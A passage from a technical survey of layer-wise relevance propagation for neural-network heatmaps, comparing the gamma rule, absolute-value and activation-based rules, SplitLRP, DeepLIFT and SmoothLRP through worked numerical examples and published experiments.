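The rule also reduces the jump in the messages when a ReLU neuron switches off. Suppose again that the example neuron feeds an output neuron with weight 1 and receives relevance 0.1. With γ = 0.25, its messages are 0.481 and −0.381, which shrink to 0.050 and −0.040 when the second contribution reaches −9.99. Under the basic rule, they would stay near 10 in absolute value until the neuron switched off.

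Compared with the alpha-beta rule, the gamma rule adjusts β to each neuron. For an active neuron with cancellation ratio c, the inputs with negative contributions together receive −β times the relevance, where

β = c / (1 − c + γ)

This is always less than 1/γ, so with γ = 0.25 it stays below 4. It is close to zero when there is little to cancel. For example, contributions of +10 and −0.001 give messages of about 1.0001 and −0.0001, whereas the alpha-beta rule with β = 1 gives 2 and −1. The messages do not jump if the negative contribution disappears, because the gamma rule has no separate negative quotient that could become 0/0.

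Samek and colleagues use deep Taylor decomposition to derive the gamma rule from a root point relatively close to the input. If both inputs of the example neuron are 1, the root point for γ = 0.25 is about (0.95, 0.96). This is between the root points of the basic rule, (0, 0), and the z-plus rule, (0.99, 1), but much closer to that of the z-plus rule. Samek and colleagues include the bias in the denominator as an extra input, so a positive bias is also multiplied by 1 + γ.

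### The amplification factor

Maess and colleagues derive how γ changes the amplification factor. Let n be the total size of the negative contributions. The numerators of an active neuron's messages have absolute values that add up to (1 + γ)p + n, and the denominator is (1 + γ)p − n. The numerator total is 2n larger than the denominator, so

A_j = ((1 + γ)p + n) / ((1 + γ)p − n) = 1 + 2n / ((1 + γ)p − n)

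Dividing the last fraction by p above and below gives

A_j = 1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

With c = 0.99 and γ = 0.25 this is 1 + 1.98/0.26 = 8.62, as in the table. The factor increases with c at every γ, so the neuron with the highest cancellation ratio has the largest factor in its layer whatever γ the user chooses. For an active neuron without a bias, c is below 1, so the factor stays below 1 + 2/γ, which is 9 when γ = 0.25.

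The gamma rule greatly reduces the worst-case bound for a whole network because the bound is the product of the factors of all layers. If the highest cancellation ratio is 0.9 in each of ten layers, the bound is about 6 × 10^12 with the basic rule, 8 × 10^7 with γ = 0.25 and 16,000 with γ = 1. Real networks usually stay far below these bounds, so the bounds are of little use for finding which γ gives the best heatmaps.

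### Stability against target sensitivity

Maess and colleagues looked for the best γ in experiments with two image classifiers, using 100 images for each. They applied the gamma rule in the first three blocks of layers of a pretrained VGG-16 for ImageNet photographs. The second classifier was a network for handwritten digits that they had made unnecessarily deep so that it would be hard to explain, and they used the gamma rule in every layer except the last.

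For each image, Maess and colleagues computed a heatmap for every output, scaled it to add up to 1, and made it one column of a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The largest singular value is the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector of output values, and they use its inverse to measure stability. They measure target sensitivity as the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. If only one singular value is above zero, the heatmaps for all classes are the same apart from scale, as happens when the z-plus rule makes heatmaps converge in deep networks.

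In both classifiers, stability rose and target sensitivity fell as γ increased. On VGG-16, heatmaps with γ = 0.005 were noisy but differed between classes. With γ = 0.3 the noise was gone, but the heatmaps might no longer show which features belonged to which class. Part of the measured fall in sensitivity may simply reflect smaller relevances, since the measure includes the largest singular value and therefore also rises when noise inflates the heatmaps. Multiplying stability by sensitivity removes this effect of scale, and Maess and colleagues use the product as their combined score. They compared it with pixel flipping, which they stopped after removing 5% of the image, and with the entropy of the heatmap. The best values of γ were:

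| Measure | VGG-16 | Digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.10 |

On VGG-16, two of the three measures, pixel flipping and entropy, were best at a gamma of 0.3, which is too insensitive according to the spectral analysis. For pixel flipping, this is probably because the test uses the heatmap for only one class per image. If a photograph shows a single object, a heatmap can score well by highlighting that object, even if it would look the same for every other class. Entropy was originally a test for noise, but Maess and colleagues found that it also penalises stable heatmaps with low sensitivity, because these spread relevance over too many pixels. Despite this penalty, entropy was still best at 0.3 on VGG-16.

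It is unclear whether the combined score is a better guide. It is 1 when all heatmaps are the same and could reach about 32 for 1,000 classes, but the best median for the gamma rule on VGG-16 was 1.24. At that score, the strongest pattern accounts for about 65% of the total squared strength. SmoothGrad (1.31) and Integrated Gradients (1.26) scored slightly higher, but in pixel flipping the gamma rule tied with SmoothGrad and beat Integrated Gradients. The experiments support a γ well above zero, but not one particular value.

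Heatmap quality is only loosely tied to worst-case amplification. The preferred gamma of 0.04 still allows an amplification factor of 40.6 at the example neuron. Across ten layers, each with a cancellation ratio of 0.9, it would lower the bound on total amplification only from 6 × 10^12 to about 3 × 10^11.

### Neurons with negative pre-activations

All of this holds for active ReLU neurons. When a neuron's pre-activation is negative, the gamma rule moves the denominator toward zero. For example, with contributions of +8 and −10 and γ = 0.25, the positive contribution counts as 10 and the denominator is exactly 0. The basic rule would divide by −2 and send the two inputs −4 and 5 times the neuron's relevance.

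This is more dangerous than a small denominator under the basic rule. The basic rule's denominator is zero only when the neuron's pre-activation is zero, and the neuron then usually has no relevance to pass on. The gamma rule's denominator is zero when n = (1 + γ)p, where the pre-activation is −γp. In this example the pre-activation is −2, so the neuron can have considerable relevance if its activation function lets negative values through.

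ResNets contain many such neurons even though they use ReLU. Each block adds its input to the result of its last convolution and applies ReLU only afterwards. For example, if the convolution produces −2 and the skip connection adds 5, the block outputs 3, and the −2 has contributed to that output. In the GitHub discussion about ResNet50, the user had applied the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 to the lower layers. A Zennit developer replied that he had seen the same instability in other programs that combined the gamma rule with ResNets.

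A test on the smaller ResNet18 without biases fits this explanation. The participant who ran it listed the range and sum of the relevances at every layer. They described the default settings as broken and a γ of 4 as better. With γ = 4, the denominator is zero only if the negative contributions are five times as large as the positive ones, which is probably much rarer than a ratio of 1.25.

Another disadvantage of a large γ is that it reverses the signs of the messages at these neurons. Suppose the neuron with contributions of +8 and −10 has relevance −2, equal to its pre-activation. The basic rule gives its inputs 8 and −10. With γ = 4 they receive −2.67 and 0.67, so the input that raised the output is treated as having lowered it. The z-plus rule would give −2 and 0. One participant in the discussion also raised this problem and asked whether negative contributions should receive the relevance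 when the output is negative.

### Favouring the sign of the output

The same participant proposed a symmetric gamma rule, which strengthens the positive contributions if the neuron's output is positive and the negative ones if it is negative. In a small experiment with it, the total relevance at the input stayed bounded and the heatmaps looked sensible. Another participant pointed out that artefacts also come from the shortcuts in ResNet50 that skip every second pixel to reduce the resolution. These artefacts could also have contributed to the bright spots, and they would remain if the gamma rule were changed.

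Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, use a generalised gamma rule of this kind, which they credit to work by Keyl and colleagues from 2022. For a neuron with a positive pre-activation it is the ordinary rule. For a negative one, z_ij^- replaces z_ij^+:

R(i←j) = (z_ij + γ z_ij^-) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z_kj^-) · R_j

With γ = 0.25, the contribution of −10 becomes −12.5, and the denominator is 8 − 12.5 = −4.5. If the neuron's relevance is 1, it sends messages of −1.78 and 2.78. If its relevance is −2, the messages are 3.56 and −5.56, which have the same signs as under the basic rule. The added term always has the same sign as the pre-activation, so it moves the denominator away from zero. The formula for the amplification factor still applies if c is the smaller of the two totals divided by the larger, here 0.8, which gives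 a factor of 4.56. The rule requires an activation function that is zero at zero, such as tanh or GELU.

The generalised rule also solves a problem with negative inputs. Many papers write the ordinary gamma rule with weights instead of contributions, as x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij^+). The two versions are the same if all inputs are positive, as they are after a ReLU layer. But if the example neuron has inputs 1 and −1 and weights 10 and 9.9, the weight version multiplies both contributions by 1.25, because both weights are positive. The messages remain 100 and −99, so the rule does not stabilise them.

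Bley and colleagues provide some evidence of how much γ helps, although their aim was to explain uncertainty. They trained ensembles of ten ReLU networks on seven regression datasets and measured uncertainty as the variance of the ten predictions. They then computed the relevance of every input in each network separately, and counted an input as a source of uncertainty if its relevance varied between the networks. They did this once with the generalised gamma rule, using γ = 0.2 in every layer, and once with gradient × input. Gradient × input equals the basic rule in these networks, so the comparison is effectively between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.

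They then removed inputs in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the remaining uncertainty, where a smaller area is better. The area averaged 0.269 for the gamma rule and 0.291 for gradient × input, with the gamma rule better on six datasets and equal on the seventh. When they replaced the ensemble with one network that randomly switches off some of its neurons, the averages were 0.354 and 0.371, respectively. The gamma rule was better on four datasets, equal on two and worse on one. The advantage is consistent but modest, and the networks had only three hidden layers.

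### A condition on γ

Binder and colleagues prove bounds for the ordinary gamma rule over many layers, as they do for the alpha-beta rule. Their Lemma 8 requires γ to be greater than 1 and large enough that every neuron with a positive contribution satisfies

n < √γ · p

An active ReLU neuron without a bias always meets this condition, because n is smaller than p. The condition restricts γ only if some neurons have negative pre-activations or stay active because of a positive bias. Contributions of +8 and −10 require a γ above 1.56, and contributions of +1 and −10 require one above 100. If the condition holds, the denominator is greater than (1 + γ − √γ)p, which is positive, so no neuron can come close to the critical point where n = (1 + γ)p.

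For γ of at least 4, the positive relevances after t backward steps then add up to at most

2^(t−1) · ((1 + γ) / (1 + γ − √γ))^t

With γ = 100 and ten layers, this limit is about 1,450. The amplification factor gives a much lower limit. The condition keeps n/p below 10, so each layer multiplies the total absolute relevance by at most 1.22, and after ten layers the positive part is at most 4.1. Unlike the bounds for the alpha-beta rule, both limits depend indirectly on the weights, because the weights determine how large γ has to be.

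The condition requires values of γ far above those that Maess and colleagues preferred. Binder and colleagues used γ = 100 and γ = 1,000 to test how quickly averages of heatmaps converge, but did not check whether the condition held. On ResNet-50 with altered colours, the difference between two averages was 1,221 to 1,581 times as large for the squared gradient as for γ = 1,000. The ratio was similar for the z-plus rule, which is the limit of the gamma rule for large γ. On Swin-V2-Tiny, an image transformer, the ratio was 4,598 to 4,960 for γ = 1,000, compared with 52,691 to 78,109 for the z-plus rule.

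Neurons that violate the condition may explain this gap, since the activation function in such transformers can output negative values. Occasional extreme heatmaps may also explain a result on ResNet-50, where averaging 100 copies instead of 25 increased the advantage of the z-plus rule over the gradient but reduced that of γ = 100 from 1,179 to 983. A larger set of copies is more likely to include one with a denominator near zero, whose inflated heatmap can dominate the average.

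### Different rules at different depths

Since each rule has different weaknesses, researchers often combine several in a composite. Samek and colleagues recommend choosing the rule for each layer by its depth. They suggest the basic rule only for the very top layers, near the output, where the function that remains to be explained is simple and the rule follows it closely. For the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions, they suggest the epsilon rule, which removes the relevance of neurons with weak or contradictory inputs.

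Further down the network, relevance has passed through many nonlinear layers, and shattered gradients make the basic rule noisy. Samek and colleagues argue that it is then hard to identify whether a single pixel has a positive or negative effect, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of neighbouring pixels. Rules that favour positive contributions, such as the gamma and alpha-beta rules, do this. The loss of target sensitivity also matters less here if the upper layers have already sent the relevance for different classes to different neurons.

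The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative, especially after standardisation. One option is the z^B rule from deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel, l_i and h_i. It replaces the contribution z_ij with

x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij^+ − h_i w_ij^-

For a positive weight this equals (x_i − l_i) w_ij, and for a negative weight it equals (x_i − h_i) w_ij. Neither can be negative if the pixel value x_i is between its limits l_i and h_i, so the terms in the denominator can't cancel.

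The gamma rule can also form a gradual composite, with a smaller γ near the output. Bley and colleagues used γ = 0.01 in the fully connected layers and 0.1 in the convolutional layers of VGG-16 networks for photographs of faces. For electricity prices, they used 0.1 and 0.3. They don't report results for other values.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues developed a simpler composite, which they suggested as best practice for deep convolutional networks (*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, 2019). Mamalakis and colleagues tested it on circles and squares, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers. Other networks may need different rules. For the network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, Samek and colleagues preferred the z-plus rule in every layer of the image-processing part, because it had performed better than a composite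 of the alpha-beta and epsilon rules in earlier tests of whether the relevance was on the right objects.

Samek and colleagues suggest starting with the z-plus rule in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameter to choose. If the task has an objective measure of quality, they recommend searching over rules and parameters instead.

### Automatic tuning

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) ran such a search on VGG-16. It tuned the alpha-beta and epsilon rules, but not the gamma rule, and α or ε could differ between layers. The search used an evolution strategy, which repeatedly draws random settings, keeps the better ones, and draws the next settings near them. It tested 100 settings per round on 64 ImageNet photographs, for up to 300 rounds.

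They optimised three measures separately. Faithfulness is the correlation between the relevance of removed pixels and the resulting change in the output. Sparseness is high when relevance is concentrated in a few pixels. Instability, which they call average sensitivity, is the change in the heatmap when the input changes slightly.

| Rule | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
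|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.086 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Epsilon rule, tuned | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The tuned alpha-beta rule did better than the basic rule on all three measures, but the faithfulness figures are doubtful because Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1. The epsilon rule's score is also puzzling. It was worse than the basic rule's, even though the search could have reproduced the basic rule by setting ε close enough to zero.

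The comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the rule either, because it includes no alpha-beta rule with fixed settings such as α = 1 or α = 2. High sparseness is also ambiguous, since a heatmap can be sparse because a few inflated pixels hold nearly all the relevance. Zhang and colleagues found that heatmaps optimised for sparseness mainly highlighted the edges of objects. When they combined heatmaps from the three optimisations, they capped the top and bottom 1% of values to suppress outliers.

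They also tried to optimise composites by letting the program select the rule type for each layer. This made the search much larger and required more computation, and the resulting composites did not consistently outperform a single rule type with its parameter tuned separately for each layer.

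## Methods that remove the small denominator

The epsilon and gamma rules add a term to the sum of positive and negative contributions in the denominator. Other methods divide by a quantity that cancellation can't shrink, such as the sum of the absolute contributions or the number of inputs. A recent proposal rewrites the network so that its sums contain no negative terms. DeepLIFT uses a quotient that stays bounded as its denominator approaches zero.

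### Dividing by absolute values

The simplest replacement takes the absolute value of every contribution:

R(i←j) = |z_ij| / Σ_k |z_kj| · R_j

For the example neuron, with contributions of +10 and −9.9 and relevance 1, the messages are 10/19.9 = 0.503 and 9.9/19.9 = 0.497. They add up to 1, and the amplification factor is 1 at any cancellation ratio. If the second contribution changes to −9.99, each message changes by less than 0.003. The denominator is zero only if every contribution is zero.

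This method discards the sign of each contribution. The second input reduced the neuron's output almost to zero, yet it receives almost half of the relevance, as if it had supported the output. Heatmaps for different classes should also become similar in deep networks, as they do under the z-plus rule, because each layer's matrix has no negative entries.

The rule z_ij / Σ_k |z_kj| keeps the sign in the numerator and gives messages of 0.503 and −0.497. These add up to 0.005, so 99.5% of the relevance is lost. For an active neuron without a bias, this rule is the same as an epsilon rule with ε = 2n, where n is the total size of the negative contributions. Here ε is 19.8, the value at which the epsilon rule reduces the amplification factor to 1.

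Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024) returned to absolute values in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. According to *Explaining AI Explainability* in Communications of the ACM, they wanted to address the case of the example neuron, where a large positive and a large negative value from the layer below tend to cancel, and their method, absLRP, normalises by the absolute final output of each neuron in a layer.

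Taking absolute values rules out a small denominator only if the method does it before adding the contributions. The example neuron's contributions sum to 0.1, so taking the absolute value of the sum changes nothing, and dividing by it would still give 100 and −99. The name "relative absolute magnitude" suggests that absLRP takes the absolute values before the addition.

### Relative Attributing Propagation

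*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) uses absolute values but produces heatmaps with both signs. The method was motivated by a problem with the alpha-beta rule at β = 1. A strongly active neuron often contributes positively to some neurons above and negatively to others. It then receives large relevances of both signs, which cancel and can leave it with little relevance despite its large influence. On photographs, this removed much of the relevance on the object and left a mixture of positive and negative pixels close together.

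The method, RAP for short, applies the absolute-value rule once, between the output and the layer below it. In each further layer, the inputs with positive contributions together receive the neuron's full relevance R_j. The inputs with negative contributions receive an additional positive amount,

ν_j = R_j · Σ_i |z_ij^-| / Σ_i |z_ij|

RAP divides each group's amount among its members in proportion to their contributions. This distributes too much relevance, so RAP sums the excess over the whole layer and subtracts it in equal parts from all active neurons of the lower layer.

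The example neuron sends a relevance of 1 to its first input and 0.497 to its second. If these are the only active neurons in their layer, each loses 0.249, leaving 0.751 and 0.249. If eight other neurons are active too, each of the ten loses 0.0497. The two inputs end with 0.950 and 0.448, and the other eight with −0.0497 each, although they contributed nothing to the example neuron.

Nam and colleagues encountered cancellation when choosing the formula for ν_j. With signed contributions in the denominator, the ratio "degenerated" because the numerator was much larger than the denominator. For the example neuron, the ratio would have been −9.9/0.1 = −99 instead of 0.497. With absolute values in the denominator, the ratio stays below one half for any active neuron without a bias, so one backward step, including the subtraction, can at most double the total absolute relevance.

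RAP conserves relevance, but it assigns positive relevance to neurons with a large influence in either direction and negative relevance to neurons with little influence. In the open-topped 4 from the first LRP experiments, the gap at the top counts strongly against a "9", so it could receive positive relevance in the heatmap for "9".

Nam and colleagues tested RAP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with photographs from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. They measured how much relevance fell inside the object, how well the positive area matched the object's outline, and how the output changed when they perturbed regions of the image. They report that RAP did considerably better than existing methods on all three measures. The first two particularly favor RAP because its equal subtraction gives negative relevance to weakly involved neurons, many of which likely represent the background, so the clean separation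 of object and background results partly from how the method defines its signs.

### Dividing by the number of inputs

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, drop the sum altogether. If neuron j has M_j inputs, its messages are

R(i←j) = z_ij · R_j / M_j

The rule multiplies the total that each lower neuron receives by another constant, which depends on the number of connections. The example neuron sends 5 and −4.95, or 5 and −4.995 if its second contribution changes to −9.99. The messages stay finite even if the contributions cancel exactly. The rule also has no parameter to choose, which Nyiri and Gibaru consider an important advantage over the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules.

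They say that the rule satisfies conservation up to a factor. At a neuron without a bias, the messages add up to

Σ_i R(i←j) = (z_j / M_j) · R_j

so the factor is different for every neuron. The example neuron passes on a total of 0.05, while a neuron with contributions of 6 and 4 and the same relevance passes on 5. Someone could rescale the finished heatmap so that it adds up to the output, but this would not restore the shares inside the network.

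Each neuron's relevance contains its activation as a factor. Without the division, this factor no longer cancels, so every path through the network is also weighted by the activations along it. This has a large effect on weakly active neurons. Suppose the example neuron and the neuron with contributions of 6 and 4 both feed the output with weight 1. The basic rule gives the example neuron's inputs relevances of 10 and −9.9, and the other neuron's inputs 6 and 4. Relative LRP gives the same four inputs relevances in the proportions 0.5, −0.495, 30 and 20, so the inputs of the nearly cancelled neuron almost vanish from the heatmap.

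This may be a reasonable choice, but it depends on an arbitrary scale. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights by 1,000, as in the example for the epsilon rule, leaves the basic rule's relevances unchanged but makes the neuron's messages under Relative LRP 1,000 times as large. Even the epsilon rule is less sensitive to this change, because rescaling a neuron can at most make it absorb none of its relevance or all of it.

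Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge that a small denominator also returns in residual networks. Relevance travels back through a residual block along two branches, the convolutions and the skip connection. Without the usual normalisation, their relevances can have very different magnitudes, which produced artefacts in the heatmaps. Nyiri and Gibaru multiply each branch by the ratio of its total relevance at the end of the block to its total at the beginning. These totals are signed sums, so the denominator can be small when positive and negative relevances cancel. If a branch holds relevances of +10 and −9.9 at the beginning of the block and a total of 1 at the end, the multiplier is 1/0.1 = 10, and the relevances become 100 and −99. The multiplier applies to the whole branch, so it would inflate an entire heatmap instead of a few pixels.

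The experiments give only weak support. In one, a small convolutional network classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Nyiri and Gibaru kept a certain percentage of the pixels, choosing the most relevant ones, turned the rest black, and measured the accuracy again. All the LRP variants exceeded 95% accuracy after only a small increase in the number of pixels kept, so the test hardly distinguished between them. When they ranked pixels by absolute relevance, 5% of the pixels were enough for Relative LRP to exceed 98% for every digit. They kept the relevant pixels because removing them leaves a mask whose shape could influence the network. But the kept pixels also form a shape, which may look like the digit.

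The comparison also included an alpha-beta rule with both weights at 0.5 in the original sign convention. This rule gives the example neuron's inputs 0.5 each, as the absolute-value rule does. Its weights are outside the range the rule's inventors allowed. Nyiri and Gibaru also used a modified VGG16 with 98% accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs. In example images, they found that Relative LRP did not give irrelevant inputs the highest values.

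In their next paper, *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) return to exact conservation. They treat LRP as an optimisation problem in which the backward flow of relevance must be as similar as possible to the forward flow of activations while conserving relevance. Different measures of similarity lead to the known rules and to a new one, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which is computed iteratively.

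They also propose a rule that divides each neuron's relevance between its positive and negative contributions according to its activation. The positive contributions receive a share equal to the activation divided by the highest activation in the layer, and the negative contributions receive the rest. If the highest activation is 10, the example neuron sends 0.01 to its first input and 0.99 to the second, which reduced its activation. Cancellation can no longer make the denominators small, but the rule again loses the sign of each contribution. It still had the highest faithfulness of the rules tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network.

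Gibaru and Nyiri perturbed VGG-16 with a standard deviation of 10^-5. The basic rule's heatmap changed by 1.5%, while the other rules' heatmaps changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. The two authors relate the larger change to the jump in the basic rule's relevances when a ReLU neuron switches on or off. This jump occurs even where the basic rule reduces to gradient × input and no division remains, so a better denominator is only part of what the other rules offer.

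### Two streams without negative weights

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, change the network instead of the propagation rule, rewriting a trained ReLU network as the difference of two streams, g − h, whose weights are all zero or positive. Both streams are monotone, meaning their outputs never fall when an input rises.

The construction represents every activation as a difference, x_i = s_i − t_i. It also splits every weight into its positive part w_ij^+ and the size of its negative part, |w_ij^-|. Each original neuron then has two sums:

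u_j = Σ_i (w_ij^+ s_i + |w_ij^-| t_i)

v_j = Σ_i (|w_ij^-| s_i + w_ij^+ t_i)

A negative weight takes its input from one stream to the other instead of subtracting it. The difference u_j − v_j is the original pre-activation. To apply the ReLU without leaving this form, Zimmermann and Loho use the identity

max(0, u_j − v_j) = max(u_j, v_j) − v_j

The neuron passes on max(u_j, v_j) in the first stream and v_j in the second, and the next layer repeats the procedure. A bias works like a weight on an extra input of 1.

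If both inputs of the example neuron are 1, the weights are 10 and −9.9, and the second stream starts at zero, then u = 10 and v = 9.9. The neuron passes on both values, and their difference is the original output of 0.1. Neither sum contains a negative term, so LRP within a stream has an amplification factor of 1.

The cancellation still happens when h is subtracted from g. If LRP explains both streams, the first input receives 10 from g and the second receives 9.9 from h. Subtracting the heatmaps gives 10 and −9.9, the same messages the basic rule produces for a relevance of 0.1. Zimmermann and Loho avoid this in their version of LRP, SplitLRP, by starting only from the output of g. SplitLRP therefore explains a value of 10 when the network's output is 0.1. In deeper networks, some of g's relevance also reaches the second stream through negative weights, and Zimmermann and Loho offer the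 difference between the relevance in the two streams as an additional heatmap.

Postponing the subtraction makes the activations grow. In the earlier ten-layer network with weights of 10 and −9, every original activation is 1. The two streams hold 10 and 9 after the first layer, 181 and 180 after the second, and about 3 × 10^12 each at the output, where they still differ by 1. The relevances reached the same sizes under the basic rule, so the growth has moved from the backward pass to the forward pass.

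Zimmermann and Loho observed this in VGG16. Although they corrected the difference between the streams at every layer, activations in the late layers reached about 10^18 without stabilisation, with numerical errors of about 10^9. They used double precision, but adjacent double-precision numbers near 10^18 are 128 apart, which is too coarse to represent a typical class score as the difference between two of them. The SplitLRP heatmaps were almost entirely white, with a few random artefacts.

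One remedy multiplies a layer's activations by 0.1 whenever any of them exceeds 10, then shifts the two streams so that their difference matches the original activation. Shifting both streams by the same amount does not change their difference or their gradients, but it does affect LRP, which divides relevance according to the actual values.

They also tested setting the streams to half the original activation and minus half of it. For the example neuron, the first sum becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, and a relevance of 1 again becomes 100 and −99. With this split, the highest relevance at layer 7 of VGG16 fell on the object in 70% of images, compared with 84% with the usual stabilisation. At layer 26, the heatmaps became less stable, although the relevance was slightly better placed.

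Zimmermann and Loho evaluated the methods on 566 photographs with known object outlines, after using 50 others to choose each method's layer and settings. The table compares SplitLRP with the gamma rule at γ = 0.25 and with random heatmaps. The pointing game score is the proportion of images in which the highest relevance is on the object. Pixel flipping measures how much the class score falls over the first 20% of pixels flipped, and maximum sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

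| Network and method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SplitLRP (layer 26) | 0.871 | 1.473 | 0.282 |
| VGG16, gamma rule (layer 14) | 0.611 | 2.255 | 0.491 |
| VGG16, random | 0.458 | 1.585 | – |
| ResNet18, SplitLRP | 0.587 | 0.697 | 0.755 |
| ResNet18, gamma rule | 0.852 | 1.737 | 0.521 |
| ResNet18, random | 0.440 | 1.067 | – |

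On VGG16, SplitLRP was more stable and located the object more often, but did worse than random in pixel flipping. At layer 7, its pixel-flipping score rose to 2.29, while the share of relevance on the object fell from 0.588 to 0.092. On ResNet18, SplitLRP did worse than the gamma rule on all three measures. The paper's strongest results come from SplitCAM, which combines the streams' activations with modified gradients and does not use LRP.

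SplitLRP also depends very little on the upper layers. When Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of VGG16's last three layers with random numbers, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was at least 0.999 for SplitLRP and 0.08 for gradient × input. They say SplitLRP's heatmaps change so little because gradients explode in streams with non-negative weights. The result also fits the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved for non-negative matrices.

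### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT still divides by a number that can be small, but the numerator shrinks along with it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes the method, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, such as a black image. The relevances add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs. A neuron's bias is the same for both inputs, so it cancels when they are compared.

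The simpler version of DeepLIFT, the Rescale rule, gives each neuron a multiplier:

m_j = (g(z_j) − g(z_j^0)) / (z_j − z_j^0)

Here z_j^0 is the pre-activation for the reference input. The multiplier replaces the derivative in the backward pass. It is the average slope of the activation function between the two points, so it can't exceed the steepest slope. For a ReLU it lies between 0 and 1.

Using differences from a reference solves the problem with activation functions that are not zero at zero. For a sigmoid with a pre-activation of 0.1 and a reference pre-activation of zero, the multiplier is (0.525 − 0.5)/0.1 = 0.25, whereas LRP's ratio g(z)/z is 5.25. If the derivative of the explained output with respect to the neuron's activation is 1, the inputs of the example neuron receive 2.50 and −2.47, compared with 52.5 and −52.0 under LRP.

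Rounding can still make the quotient inaccurate if both differences are tiny. For a pre-activation of 10^-7, single precision rounds the sigmoid's output to exactly 0.5, so the multiplier would be 0 instead of 0.25. DeepLIFT therefore uses the derivative instead of the quotient when a neuron is very close to its reference. The derivative is the limit of the quotient, so this causes no jump if the activation function is smooth there.

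The Rescale rule does not reduce cancellation itself. With a ReLU, no bias and a reference of zero, the example neuron's multiplier is 1, so its inputs receive 10 and −9.9 for an output difference of 0.1, as under the basic rule. A different reference can remove the cancellation. If the reference contributions are +10 and −9, only the second has changed, so the first input receives 0 and the second −0.9. The heatmap then shows each input's contribution to the fall in output from 1 to 0.1, so the explanation depends on the choice of reference.

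DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately. It measures the effect of the positive contributions twice, once without the negative ones and once with them already present, and takes the average. With p and n as the total sizes of the positive and negative contributions and a reference of zero, the two groups receive

Δ⁺ = ½ [g(p) − g(0)] + ½ [g(p − n) − g(−n)]

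Δ⁻ = ½ [g(−n) − g(0)] + ½ [g(p − n) − g(p)]

For the example neuron, the positive contribution raises the output by 10 if it comes first and by 0.1 if it comes second, so Δ⁺ is 5.05. The negative contribution changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −9.9 if it comes second, so Δ⁻ is −4.95. The next table shows what happens near the point where the neuron switches off.

| Second contribution | Output | Rescale | RevealCancel |
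|---|---|---|---|
| −9.9 | 0.1 | 10 and −9.9 | 5.05 and −4.95 |
| −9.99 | 0.01 | 10 and −9.99 | 5.005 and −4.995 |
| −10.1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 5 and −5 |

RevealCancel roughly halves the values and removes the jump. It also shows the conflict inside an inactive neuron, which the basic rule and gradient × input do not show. But the shares of the output can still be large, because the amplification factor of an active neuron is 1/(1 − c), where c is the cancellation ratio, and this has no upper limit. For the example neuron, the factor is 100, compared with 199 under the basic rule.

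In Zimmermann and Loho's VGG16 comparison, DeepLIFT had a maximum sensitivity of 1.053, about twice the gamma rule's 0.519 at the input layer. The two methods had nearly the same pixel-flipping scores. Bounding each neuron's multiplier evidently did not make DeepLIFT's heatmaps as stable as the gamma rule's.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothLRP (2021) leaves the propagation rule unchanged and averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Averaging works well against shattered gradients but is much less effective when a denominator is close to zero, because one extreme value can dominate the average.

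Averaging over more copies does not necessarily help. Suppose the noise makes the example neuron's pre-activation equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, while its first contribution stays near 10 and its relevance stays at 1. Among 100 copies, the smallest pre-activation is typically about 0.002, which produces a message of 5,000 and adds 50 to the average. Among 10,000 copies, the smallest is about 0.00002, which produces a message of 500,000 and again adds 50. The expected value of the message is infinite, so the average does not converge as more copies are added.

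If the relevance shrinks with the pre-activation, as in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, these extremes do not arise and the average converges. Otherwise the rule needs a stabiliser before averaging. Taking the median of the copies would also limit the influence of outliers, but the per-pixel medians may not add up to the output.

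## Residual connections, normalisation and attention

The rules described so far divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. ResNets and transformers (the architecture of most language models) also add the outputs of two branches, rescale whole vectors of activations, and multiply activations by one another. LRP needs a rule for each. Large terms can cancel in all three operations, but not all of the resulting problems come from a small denominator.

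### Adding two branches

A residual connection, or skip connection, adds a block's input to its output. If the skip connection supplies u and the block supplies v, the basic rule treats the sum as a neuron with two contributions:

R(u) = u / (u + v) · R

R(v) = v / (u + v) · R

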